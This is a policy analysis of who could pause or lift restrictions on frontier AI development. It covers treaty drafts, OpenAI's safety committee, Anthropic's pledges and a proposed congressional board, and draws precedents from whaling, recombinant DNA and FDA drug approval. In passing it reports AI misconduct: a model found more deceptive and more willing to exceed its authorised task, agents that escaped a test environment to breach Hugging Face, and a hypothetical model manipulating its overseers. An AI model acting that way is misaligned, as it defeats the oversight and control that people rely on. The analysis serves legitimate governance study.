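*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that would give specialists more of the power to act. The treaty would require rigorous oversight of training above a compute threshold. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and internal governance. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Britain, the United States, Japan and several other countries already have such institutes or similar bodies.

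This is an emergency power over particular projects. Development could continue unless the institutes agreed that a risk was unacceptable, whereas an expert veto would block it by default. The institutes are also not wholly separate from the governments that created them. A minister who disliked a pause might be able to put pressure on the national institute, so it would matter a great deal whether one institute could start or end a pause without the others.

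Scholefield and colleagues also review earlier treaty proposals. One, by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, would have member countries meet in Geneva at least once a year to review a limit of 10<sup>21</sup> operations. Another, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, would prohibit development above a level of unacceptable risk until adequate means of safety and control became available. Someone would still have to decide when developers had met that condition.

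The Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025, raises the same difficulty. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", as Scher and colleagues quote it, and strong public support. The scientific condition resembles an expert veto held by a whole field, but a field has no chair or voting rules. If 80% of academic researchers thought superintelligence was safe to build and most specialists in AI safety disagreed, it would be hard to say whether there was a consensus. It is also hard to say whether scientists employed by AI companies should count. The public condition goes further than an expert veto, because the ban would stay in place without public support even if scientists agreed unanimously to lift it.

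A short public statement can reasonably leave the conditions for ending a ban to later drafters. Scher and colleagues present their agreement as a picture of what the ban could look like in practice, but its articles would let two governments end the ban without consulting scientists or the public.

### Plan A and bargaining between governments

Governments also decide in Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, released in July 2026. The group's *AI 2040* recommends this scenario, in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The researchers believe that people can slow superintelligence but can't prevent it forever, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

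Under the plan outlined in *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country first publicly declares its computing infrastructure, and all new training runs pause while governments negotiate. The governments then form a Consortium, which steers AI development.

The scenario gives little detail on how the Consortium decides what to forbid. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes the main passage, in which national leaders bargain, threaten and yell at each other until President Xi agrees to ban a practice if the United States does too. Regulators in each country settle the details, and training practices end up banned everywhere if they are "generally agreed to be unsafe by a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)".

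The passage gives experts no formal role, though they might persuade the leaders who do the bargaining. The rule also doesn't make restrictions harder to ease than to tighten, since a ban would presumably last only as long as the majority behind it. It would be difficult to apply as well, because nobody can measure clout. Suppose the United States had 40% of it, China 35% and everyone else 25%. China and the others could ban a practice over American objections. If the United States had 51%, the others could not outvote it. Each government would therefore have strong reason to dispute the figures, and they might find out who was right only by carrying out their threats.

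*Is it Actually a Deal?* describes Plan A as a channel for the "well-informed brute exercise of force". The plan would let the United States and China each destroy the other's AI computing if the agreement broke down. The essay argues that before accepting such a risk, both countries would want to know how they would settle disputes without resorting to destruction. Treaties usually supply a procedure for this, and the essay cites the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system as an example. It also argues that there is little reason to expect wise decisions from bargaining based on clout, although the Consortium in the scenario makes several, including pausing the development of more capable AI.

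A Plan A co-author replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose. He thought the threat of mutual destruction and openness about research would improve on the present situation, even if governments had to improvise case by case. He also invited critics to propose something better.

According to the essay, probably no fixed procedure would satisfy both countries, since a rule acceptable to one would tend to be unacceptable to the other. The consensus rule in the MIRI draft is a plausible answer because neither country can be outvoted under it. However, it also allows one government's objection to end an emergency measure, as happens on day 30 of the example. The majority rule in the earlier draft avoids that outcome, but it would require two great powers to accept being outvoted on what they may regard as a matter of national survival.

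### Who can tighten, ease and block

An expert veto would need only a short addition to the November draft, saying that no limit can be loosened without the technical body's written consent. The addition would also have to prevent the two governments from deleting the veto by consensus and raising the limit the same day, or from dismissing a Director-General who refused consent. Even then, a government could escape the veto by withdrawing from the agreement. Article XV allows this on twelve months' notice, though the country must first give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

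| Plan | Who can tighten | Who can ease | Who can block | If nobody agrees or acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The Council by consensus; the technical body, subject to veto; the Director-General alone for 30 days | The Council by consensus, without the experts' consent | The United States or China | Existing limits stay; an emergency change lapses after 30 days |
| Earlier treaty draft | The technical staff with a Council majority; the Director-General alone for 30 days | The technical staff with a Council majority | Half of the Council members voting; the technical staff, by proposing nothing | Existing limits stay; an emergency change lapses after 30 days |
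| Scholefield and colleagues | The safety institutes, by pausing development | Nobody needs to, because training above the threshold may proceed under oversight | The safety institutes, if they find the risks unacceptable | Development continues under oversight |
| Statement on Superintelligence | No named body | No named body, and only with scientific consensus and public support | Scientists or the public, by withholding their support | The ban stays |
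| AI Futures Project, after the initial halt | A majority of nations, weighted by bargaining clout | The same majority, if it changes its mind | Nations with enough clout | A disputed practice stays legal |

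## Does any expert body already have the power to stop an AI system's release?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the closest existing example of an expert body with this power. It can halt the release of a model, and the attorneys general of two US states obtained written guarantees of that power in 2025. But its members are directors rather than technical staff, and OpenAI has not published the documents that define its authority. OpenAI did not mention the committee when it explained in August 2026 why it had paused training.

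### What OpenAI's committee may do

OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024. It oversees major releases and can delay one until the company has dealt with safety concerns, according to OpenAI (2025). An internal Safety Advisory Group also assesses risks and safeguards, but it only makes recommendations to the company's leaders.

The 2025 guarantees came out of a corporate restructuring. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which now controls a for-profit company and appoints its directors. Delaware and California reviewed the restructuring on behalf of the public the nonprofit is meant to benefit, and each agreed not to object in return for commitments. One commitment, listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), lets the committee require safety measures, including halting a release, even when a model falls within OpenAI's own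 risk thresholds.

The California Attorney General (2025) also obtained a promise of a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. A right to approve is stronger than a power to halt, because a release would have to wait for the committee to finish its review instead of going ahead unless the committee intervened. The contract would settle which rule applies, but OpenAI had revealed nothing about it by September 2026, according to the advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain (2026).

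The coalition adds that OpenAI has not explained which decisions count as "safety and security". Starting a large training run might count, since the committee oversees the development of models as well as their deployment. If it doesn't count, the committee could block a model's release but not its training or its use by staff.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI needs the committee's consent to loosen its own rules, as it would under an expert veto. Those rules are mainly in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards models need as they become more dangerous. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and a European code of practice. Not For Private Gain argues that the new framework is weaker because it largely leaves out models that only staff use and makes outside testing optional. SB 53 sets a penalty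 of up to $1 million per violation for developers that break their own published frameworks, and for OpenAI those penalties apply to the Frontier Governance Framework rather than the Preparedness Framework.

A developer can also rewrite its framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the law sets a low floor. In his summary, a company adopts a safety plan of its choice and may change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

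### Who sits on the committee, and who could overrule it

According to The Decoder, when OpenAI made the committee independent of management in 2024, its members were Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. Only Kolter came from AI research. Paul Christiano, a US government adviser who once worked on OpenAI's technical staff, joined in September 2026. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that a day after joining, Christiano said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He and Kolter give the committee more expertise, but it is still made up of directors and does not test models itself.

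Neither state's agreement specifies who appoints or removes the committee's members, apart from naming Kolter as the initial chair. The agreements also don't settle whether a board can overrule the committee. If the approval right works as described, the company's board cannot go ahead without the committee's approval. The nonprofit's board is in a stronger position, because it gave the committee its powers in a written resolution of September 2024, and neither agreement expressly prevents it from reversing a particular decision. In early September 2026, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the company's board, so directors whom the committee had blocked at the company might try to overrule it through the nonprofit.

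OpenAI would face some obstacles to reversing a decision by the committee. When the company's directors decide safety matters, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits. The nonprofit must also give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and the state could take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court. But a director could sincerely believe that a quick release served the mission, and OpenAI might argue that reversing one decision did not change the committee's authority.

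The committee has used its power. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that it had met no pushback. He had declined to discuss this with the Associated Press in late 2025, citing the confidentiality of the committee's proceedings, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. His testimony is the best public evidence that the committee matters, although OpenAI has not said which models were delayed or for how long. OpenAI apparently went along each time, so nobody outside the company knows what would happen if it refused.

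### Who decided to pause in 2026

Kolter testified before OpenAI's summer pauses, so his two requests cannot explain them. After the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It then suspended reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for successful behaviour) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also held back its largest planned run, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

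OpenAI could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, so it slowed the model's development, as its Preparedness Framework required. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and on 1 September judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In both of its accounts, OpenAI writes only that "we" made these decisions, without naming an executive or indicating whether the committee approved. Not For Private Gain also points out that the framework did not yet specify safeguards for models at the critical level, although OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached it. The company was therefore working out the standard while judging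 whether Astra met it.

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and more willing to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision, but neither article identifies who made it.

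The company evidently can hold back a valuable product without an outside veto. It is harder to know what happens when executives and safety staff disagree. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) describes one such disagreement. Months before the breach, two employees emailed top executives to warn that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees say no extra security followed. The reporters saw the messages, though the employees remain anonymous.

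Staff also told Frenkel and colleagues that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. In July 2026 Brockman also took over the ChatGPT product business, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). He therefore had a say in security measures that could delay his own products.

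Since the breach, OpenAI has given its staff something like an emergency power. If automated monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The default is now to stop, whereas in late June the staff who had traced suspicious activity to a test advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI has not specified who may restart a paused activity, so an executive might resume a run an hour after a team stopped it.

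### Anthropic's pledge and the embedded evaluators

Anthropic once had a stronger commitment to pause. Under an early version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's plan for matching safeguards to capabilities, it might have needed research breakthroughs to show that a model was safe. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recounts that Anthropic acknowledged this implied a commitment to pause if capabilities advanced faster than its evidence of safety. A later version allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it.

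In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). If its safeguards fell short while a rival was a month behind, the old pledge would require it to stop, but the new policy would let it continue if it considered a month too short a lead. The commitment is therefore weaker when competitors are close. A pause by one company or country can be pointless if rivals carry on, but the change also shows how easily a company can ease a restriction it imposed on itself.

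In September 2026 Anthropic, and then OpenAI, pledged to embed outside evaluators in their operations. The evaluators' power depends on whether they may only observe, may report what they find, or may block a decision. An observer who discovers that a company has turned off its monitoring can raise the matter with the staff responsible. An evaluator with a right to report could also tell a regulator or the public. Evaluators would hold an expert veto only if the company needed their consent to proceed. Amodei's outline for legislation would leave the power to block to the government.

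On 9 October OpenAI was still finalising contracts with its evaluators and promised details in the following weeks, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It had not announced whether the evaluators would have any power to block a release. If their contracts did grant that power, it could end when the contracts end.

### A board with authority from Congress

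Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a much stronger body for a future in which the US government controls a single national project to develop AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas). An act of Congress would give a civilian-led board of technical experts the authority to approve or refuse the training of a large model at a new compute threshold. The board would also approve or refuse the use of finished models for specified kinds of research. It would have no say in strategic questions, such as whether to negotiate with a rival country after a pause, though Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that fear of a rival could affect how much risk its members accept.

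The project would have to stop at several checkpoints while developing a model. These could include the start of the main training run, further training, the model's first use by staff and any extension of its access to computers or data. At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it was safe to continue. Development would continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that teams may be unable to make such a case for very advanced models before training them, and that pauses will therefore probably be necessary.

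The proposal doesn't set the board's size but offers two five-seat nuclear bodies as models. One is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates recognised experts to it, the Senate confirms them, and no party may hold more than three seats. If the new board had five members and a supermajority meant two-thirds, lifting a restriction would take four votes, so any two members could keep it in place. That would be a full expert veto, which goes further than the nuclear safety board's powers. The Department of Energy must give that board access and respond to its recommendations, but it can reject them.

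Hastings-Woodhouse suggests simple majorities for less risky and more reversible decisions, such as changes to reporting requirements and new evaluation methods. This could weaken the veto, because three members could stop the project's teams from reporting a troubling behaviour, and all five would then vote on the next training run without knowing about it. The board would be harder to mislead if relaxing a reporting requirement needed four votes and adding one needed three.

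Staff could also start a pause. For example, a junior engineer who sees a model trying to break out of its training environment could tell a designated contact, who would stop the run at once. Within an hour, the engineer would explain the decision to the project's compliance and risk teams. If the threat seemed credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a saboteur could misuse this power, but expects that requiring senior approval for longer pauses would limit the damage.

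The board would then decide whether to resume training or extend the pause. Resuming would require a supermajority, but there is no stated rule for a split vote. If three of five members voted to resume, they would be one vote short, and the two who objected might be too few to extend the pause. The statute would need to specify that training stays stopped in that case.

The president could also order an immediate halt. The data centre would have no outside connection, so the order would have to go through the same designated contact. The project would keep this person away from the model so that it could not manipulate them. If the contact were unreachable, neither the president nor the engineer could stop the run by the intended route. The proposal includes no power for the president to restart training against the board's wishes, and no other override, though Congress could change the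 law.

### Binding force, independence, information and dismissal

The table leaves out Anthropic's pause commitment, which is a company policy and not a body.

| Body | Binding force | Independence | Access to information | Protection from dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can halt a release; California can take a dispute to court | Members are the nonprofit's directors; the chair may not be a director of the company | The chair receives what the company's board receives | No rule in either state's agreement |
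| OpenAI's safety staff | Can recommend, and should pause activity after an unresolved alarm | Employees of the company | Direct, through daily work | The company can dismiss them |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Not announced | Outside organisations under contract to the company | Not announced | Not announced |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's board | Its approval is a legal requirement | Civilian experts, perhaps chosen by the president and the Senate | The same access as on-site contractors, and a power to demand reports | No rule proposed |

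OpenAI's committee depends heavily on what others choose to tell it. Kolter may attend the company's board meetings and see its safety papers, but a warning that executives never passed to the board, like the one the two employees sent, would not reach him that way. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. To check a claim about a model's behaviour, a member would probably have to rely on the company's own staff. Hastings-Woodhouse's board could require technical teams to report at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing, and whenever a model showed a capability on a prepared list.

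None of these arrangements includes a published rule against removing an expert who says no. OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. According to Financial Express, the company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising concerns. According to The Insider, a Russian news site that cited the Associated Press, Korbak wrote that the explanation he received was about how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said talking to METR was part of his job.

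OpenAI has not given details, so outsiders cannot tell whose account is right. Either way, staff who see colleagues lose their jobs in such a dispute may become more careful about what they tell an embedded evaluator, who needs them to talk freely. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting staff in the government project take a technical disagreement to a panel outside their chain of command, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets its own staff do. A surrogate could present the case to keep the employee anonymous.

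## What happened when experts controlled the lifting of restrictions in other fields?

The outcome depended largely on whether the experts could test what they were asked to permit, and on whether the dispute was actually about safety. Whaling scientists worked out how to hunt some species safely, but governments refused to use the method. Molecular biologists relaxed the rules on their own experiments within a few years, apparently without harm. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has something close to an expert veto over new medicines, and economists have argued for fifty years about how many deaths its caution prevents or causes.

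### Whaling: the scientists were ready and the governments were not

Each member government has one vote on the International Whaling Commission. Most decisions need a simple majority, but under the 1946 convention, changing the catch limits requires three-quarters of those voting (Overheid.nl, *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst*, 1946). In 1982 the Commission reached that majority and set every commercial limit to zero from the 1985/86 season. According to the Commission's *The 'moratorium'*, members had struggled to agree on safe catches because the data were poor, and some also disliked whaling itself.

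The new clause required the Commission to assess the effects on whale stocks by 1990 and to "consider modification of this provision". Morishita (2013), in *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium*, argues from a pro-whaling position that governments meant the measure to be temporary. Britain gave this reading some support during the negotiations in 1981, when it said it had in mind "a moratorium and not a permanent ban". But the zero limit had no expiry date, and it would stay in place after the review unless the Commission agreed on another.

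The Commission's Scientific Committee then spent eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure, a method for setting safe catches. It requires only the history of catches and a series of population surveys with their margins of error, and it sets an annual catch limit for six years. The scientists tested it on simulated whale populations, including cases where whalers had misreported past catches or an environmental disaster struck. The procedure barred hunting of any population below 54% of its natural level, according to The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*.

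The scientists left one choice to governments, which was the procedure's target for the whale population after a hundred years, as a share of its size before whaling. A higher target means smaller catches. Øien, Biuw and colleagues (2024) recount in *Previous, current and future monitoring and management of common minke whales* that the committee tested targets of 60%, 66% and 72% and found all of them scientifically acceptable. The Commission chose 72%. Leaving this choice to governments was sensible, because the experts could say which targets were safe but had no special authority on how many whales people ought to want.

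In 1992 the committee unanimously recommended the procedure, and the Commission accepted it in draft. A year later, in Kyoto, the Commission declined to adopt the finished version, and the committee's chair, Philip Hammond, resigned. In his letter, which Morishita reprints, he asked what point there was in having a scientific committee if governments treated its unanimous advice "with such contempt". Hammond told The Independent that the reasons were political. He also stressed that adopting the procedure would not have ended the moratorium, because governments would still have had to settle how to kill whales humanely and who would monitor the whalers.

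The Commission adopted the procedure in 1994 but barred anyone from using it until an inspection scheme was in place. Inspection was needed because the procedure's formula relies on catch records. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) states that the Soviet Union had significantly under-reported its catches, including substantial numbers of blue whales.

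Governments then negotiated for twelve years over observers, the tracking of ships, DNA registers and who would pay. In 2005 Japan proposed a scheme that would have lifted the moratorium. It received 23 votes in favour and 29 against, with 5 abstentions, but needed 39 of the 52 votes cast. The following year the Commission's working group declared an impasse. Morishita alleges that whenever the whaling side accepted a condition, its opponents invented another. He is not neutral, but some governments had little reason to finish the scheme. The UK Government, for example, opposes all whaling except limited hunting by aboriginal communities, according to *The International Whaling Commission*. Defra's *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission* still calls commercial whaling unnecessarily cruel, an objection that a safe catch limit doesn't answer.

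Hammond's critics also had a fair point. A letter in The Independent's *Politics and science in the whaling debate* asked whether he expected a minority of whaling nations to dominate the Commission, and noted that nobody outside the committee had shown that its simulations were right. The International Whaling Commission later reported in its journal that in 2000 the scientists had decided their estimates of Antarctic minke whales were out of date, and that early analysis suggested the true numbers might be appreciably lower. The scientists had designed the procedure to cope with bad estimates, but a government that wanted to wait could reasonably cite this one as a reason.

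The moratorium is still in force after forty years. At the Commission's meeting in Hobart in autumn 2026, a resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling failed when Grenada, which had not co-sponsored it, withdrew it on the last day (Alberts 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*). The three-quarters rule also obstructs tightening. At the same meeting, a proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic fell four votes short (Rhein-Zeitung, *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*). An expert veto that applied only to easing would not have blocked the sanctuary.

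Countries that wanted to hunt whales got around the moratorium. Norway had lodged a formal objection, so the moratorium never bound it, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland rejoined the Commission with a reservation and resumed in 2006, and Japan left and resumed in 2019, according to WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026). All three have since used the committee's method, but with a 60% target, the loosest the scientists had approved, instead of the Commission's 72%. Japan's RMP Team, in *Catch limits for western North Pacific sei, Bryde's and common minke whales*, used the Norwegian computer code. The scientists' procedure therefore governs real hunts, but the Commission that requested it does not control those hunts.

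Whaling continued under the moratorium, but on a much smaller scale than before. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2024), which campaigns against whaling, counts more than 44,000 whales killed by the three countries since 1986, or a little over 1,100 a year. Commercial whalers killed nearly 3 million in the twentieth century, an average of about 30,000 a year. Governments refused to ease the moratorium and some evaded it, but it still prevented most of the killing. It also deprived coastal communities in Japan and elsewhere of a livelihood that, on the scientists' advice, some stocks could have supported.

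### Recombinant DNA: biologists regulating biologists

In recombinant DNA research, biologists join genetic material from different organisms and often insert it into bacteria, which copy it. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments. These included giving bacteria new toxin genes or resistance to antibiotics, and inserting DNA from viruses that cause cancer in animals. The usual host was *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and the scientists feared that an altered strain might spread. Researchers seem to have followed the request, although no law required them to.

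About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume paused recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead under precautions matched to the estimated risk, and that a few were too dangerous to attempt. The pause ended because the participants thought they could contain the hazards, although they had almost no direct evidence of how large the hazards were.

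The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, turned this into guidelines in June 1976. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory that followed good practice, to P4, a sealed facility with airlocks. Researchers could also use weakened bacteria. In one grade of these, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could pass on the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. Inserting random fragments of monkey DNA into *E. coli* required either a P4 laboratory with bacteria of that grade or a P3 laboratory with bacteria that had passed stricter tests. By 1980 a researcher could do much the same experiment in a P1 laboratory.

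| Date | What the change allowed | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| February 1975 | Most experiments could resume under containment | Expert judgement, with very little direct testing |
| December 1978 | Lower containment for many experiments, and exemptions for some | Workshops of specialists, and studies showing that the laboratory strain K-12 survives poorly in the gut |
| January 1980 | Most work with K-12 at the lowest level of containment | The same studies, plus experiments that tried to infect mice |
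| 1981–82 | Exemption for most K-12 work, and simpler rules for the rest | Several more years without a known illness |

The mouse experiments were the best evidence. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at NIH, working in a P4 laboratory, inserted DNA from the polyoma virus into K-12. They chose polyoma because it infects mice very easily, so any harm would be easy to detect. Mice that ate the bacteria or were injected with them did not become infected. When the researchers instead used a bacterial virus to carry two joined copies of the polyoma DNA, some injected mice became infected, though the natural virus was far more infectious. They published the results in 1979, after NIH had already made its first large relaxation of the restrictions.

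That earlier step relied heavily on a meeting of infectious-disease specialists in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. Its chair, Sherwood Gorbach, told NIH that the participants unanimously believed such insertions could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that this summary hid unresolved questions. Participants had also discussed whether K-12 might pass its new DNA to hardier bacteria, and whether it might harm a laboratory worker without starting an epidemic. The specialists had answered an important question about epidemics, but NIH and the press treated it as the only question.

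Scientists were judging their own field. NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee at first consisted almost entirely of researchers, some of whom wanted to do the experiments they were regulating. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists were making public policy in private. The committee only advised NIH's director, but he usually followed its advice. From 1978, he had to publish major changes for comment and find that they posed no significant risk to health or the environment. The government also added more members from outside science that year.

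But there are reasons to doubt that self-interest explains the whole relaxation. Scientists in the same profession had asked for the pause, which delayed their own work. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments and asked a board of residents to examine the rules. The residents also concluded that the work could proceed, with some additional precautions. In 1982 the advisory committee refused to make the guidelines voluntary, although David Baltimore, a leading figure in the field, had proposed it.

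Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that researchers had since carried out countless experiments without a reported incident, so the relaxation looks right in hindsight. But the most demanding test had not yet finished in 1978, so the relaxation would have looked just as reasonable then if K-12 had been somewhat more dangerous than the specialists believed.

### Drug approval: a veto with a measurable cost

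The FDA's history shows how much an expert body's power can depend on the default rule. Under a 1938 law, a company could normally start selling a new drug sixty days after applying unless the agency objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, doubted the safety data and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the sixty-day period each time. By the time the company withdrew its application in 1962, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad.

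Congress then reversed the default, so that no company could sell a new drug without the FDA's approval. To get approval, a company had to show through controlled trials that the drug was both safe and effective. The agency no longer had to find a fault in time to block a drug. It could refuse approval for lack of evidence alone, and a minister or president had no ordinary procedure for approving the drug instead.

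In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure how much the 1962 law had harmed patients. He found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market fell from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year after it. He also found little evidence that the law had kept out many useless drugs, judging partly by how a drug's sales changed once doctors had experience with it. He concluded that patients had lost about as much as they would have from a 5 to 10% tax on their prescriptions.

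Peltzman assumed that without the law, innovation would have followed its earlier pattern, but drug research was becoming less productive elsewhere too. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, which had no comparable law for most of that period. On those figures, American regulation may have halved productivity, which is a large effect but much less than the whole decline.

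Estimates measured in lives vary even more. Dale Gieringer, writing in the libertarian *Cato Journal* in 1985, put the deaths caused by American delay at 21,000 to 120,000 a decade, and the casualties avoided by being stricter than other countries at 5,000 to 10,000. These figures rest on a few important drugs, such as beta blockers for heart disease, so they are weak evidence about the typical application. Gieringer also compared the FDA with foreign regulators, not with a market where nobody checked drugs. The benefit of having some veto could be much greater than the benefit of having one stricter than Britain's.

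The best evidence on speed comes from a reform that left the FDA's veto over new drugs intact. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency has had targets for how quickly it decides. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss at about 56,000 years of life at most, even when they attributed to the reform all the harm from drugs that companies submitted in those years and later withdrew. Much of the delay had evidently come from a shortage of staff, so the FDA could shorten it without giving up its power to refuse a drug.

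The deadlines may themselves have caused harm. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. If Carpenter is right, reviewers sometimes approved applications to meet a deadline when they would otherwise have examined them for longer, even though a missed deadline did not mean automatic approval.

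An agency can also be too cautious for reasons unrelated to the evidence. When it approves a dangerous drug, the victims can be identified and their families can testify before Congress, whereas patients who die waiting for a good drug usually never learn that it existed. Officials therefore have more to fear from approving a bad drug than from delaying a good one, and a technical body for AI would face the same imbalance.

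The FDA's approval of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, shows the opposite failure. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. A later analysis found that patients on a high dose in one trial declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, while the other trial found no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes.

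In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab anyway. It used accelerated approval, which accepts an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The drug clearly removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The FDA had not asked its advisers to vote on whether removing amyloid was good enough evidence, so approving the drug on that basis had much the same effect as overruling them. Three of the advisers resigned.

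Biogen priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, soon restricted payment largely to patients in clinical trials, and a congressional investigation found in December 2022 that the FDA had worked unusually closely with the company during the review. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024. A related drug, lecanemab, modestly slowed decline in a large trial, which gives the FDA's theory about amyloid some support. But nobody has shown that aducanumab helps patients.

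The advisers could not have stopped the approval, because their vote was only advisory. The FDA's statisticians had also objected, while senior officials in its neuroscience office favoured the drug. A law that requires "the experts" to consent does not specify which experts within an agency must do so. If the agency's head can consent on behalf of everyone, the veto does not protect dissenting reviewers.

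### Testing, safe levels, reversal and money

Drug regulators can rely on trials because a trial limits the damage from a harmful drug to a few thousand volunteers, before millions of people take it. AI developers can also run many cheap tests on a model, and releasing it to gradually larger groups would work well for dangers such as bad medical advice. Loss of control is harder to study this way because the system might escape the test. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test environment.

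The polyoma experiments are a better precedent for that danger. The researchers picked a case in which harm would be easy to see, ran it under the strictest containment available and learned something about the ordinary cases. A single supervised training run above the limit, in an isolated facility, could provide similar evidence about AI. But that evidence would become outdated sooner than the biologists' did. Evidence about K-12 accumulated because it was the same strain in 1980 as in 1977, whereas each new frontier model may behave in ways its predecessor did not.

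Whaling and genetic engineering also had fairly direct measures of danger, such as the share of a whale population that remained or the fraction of bacteria that survived outside a laboratory. A compute threshold is based on the computation used to train a model, which is only a loose measure of its danger. AI researchers have no accepted equivalent of the 54% floor for whale stocks. If they develop one, it would be worth copying the whaling scientists' approach, in which experts identify the range they consider safe and governments choose within it.

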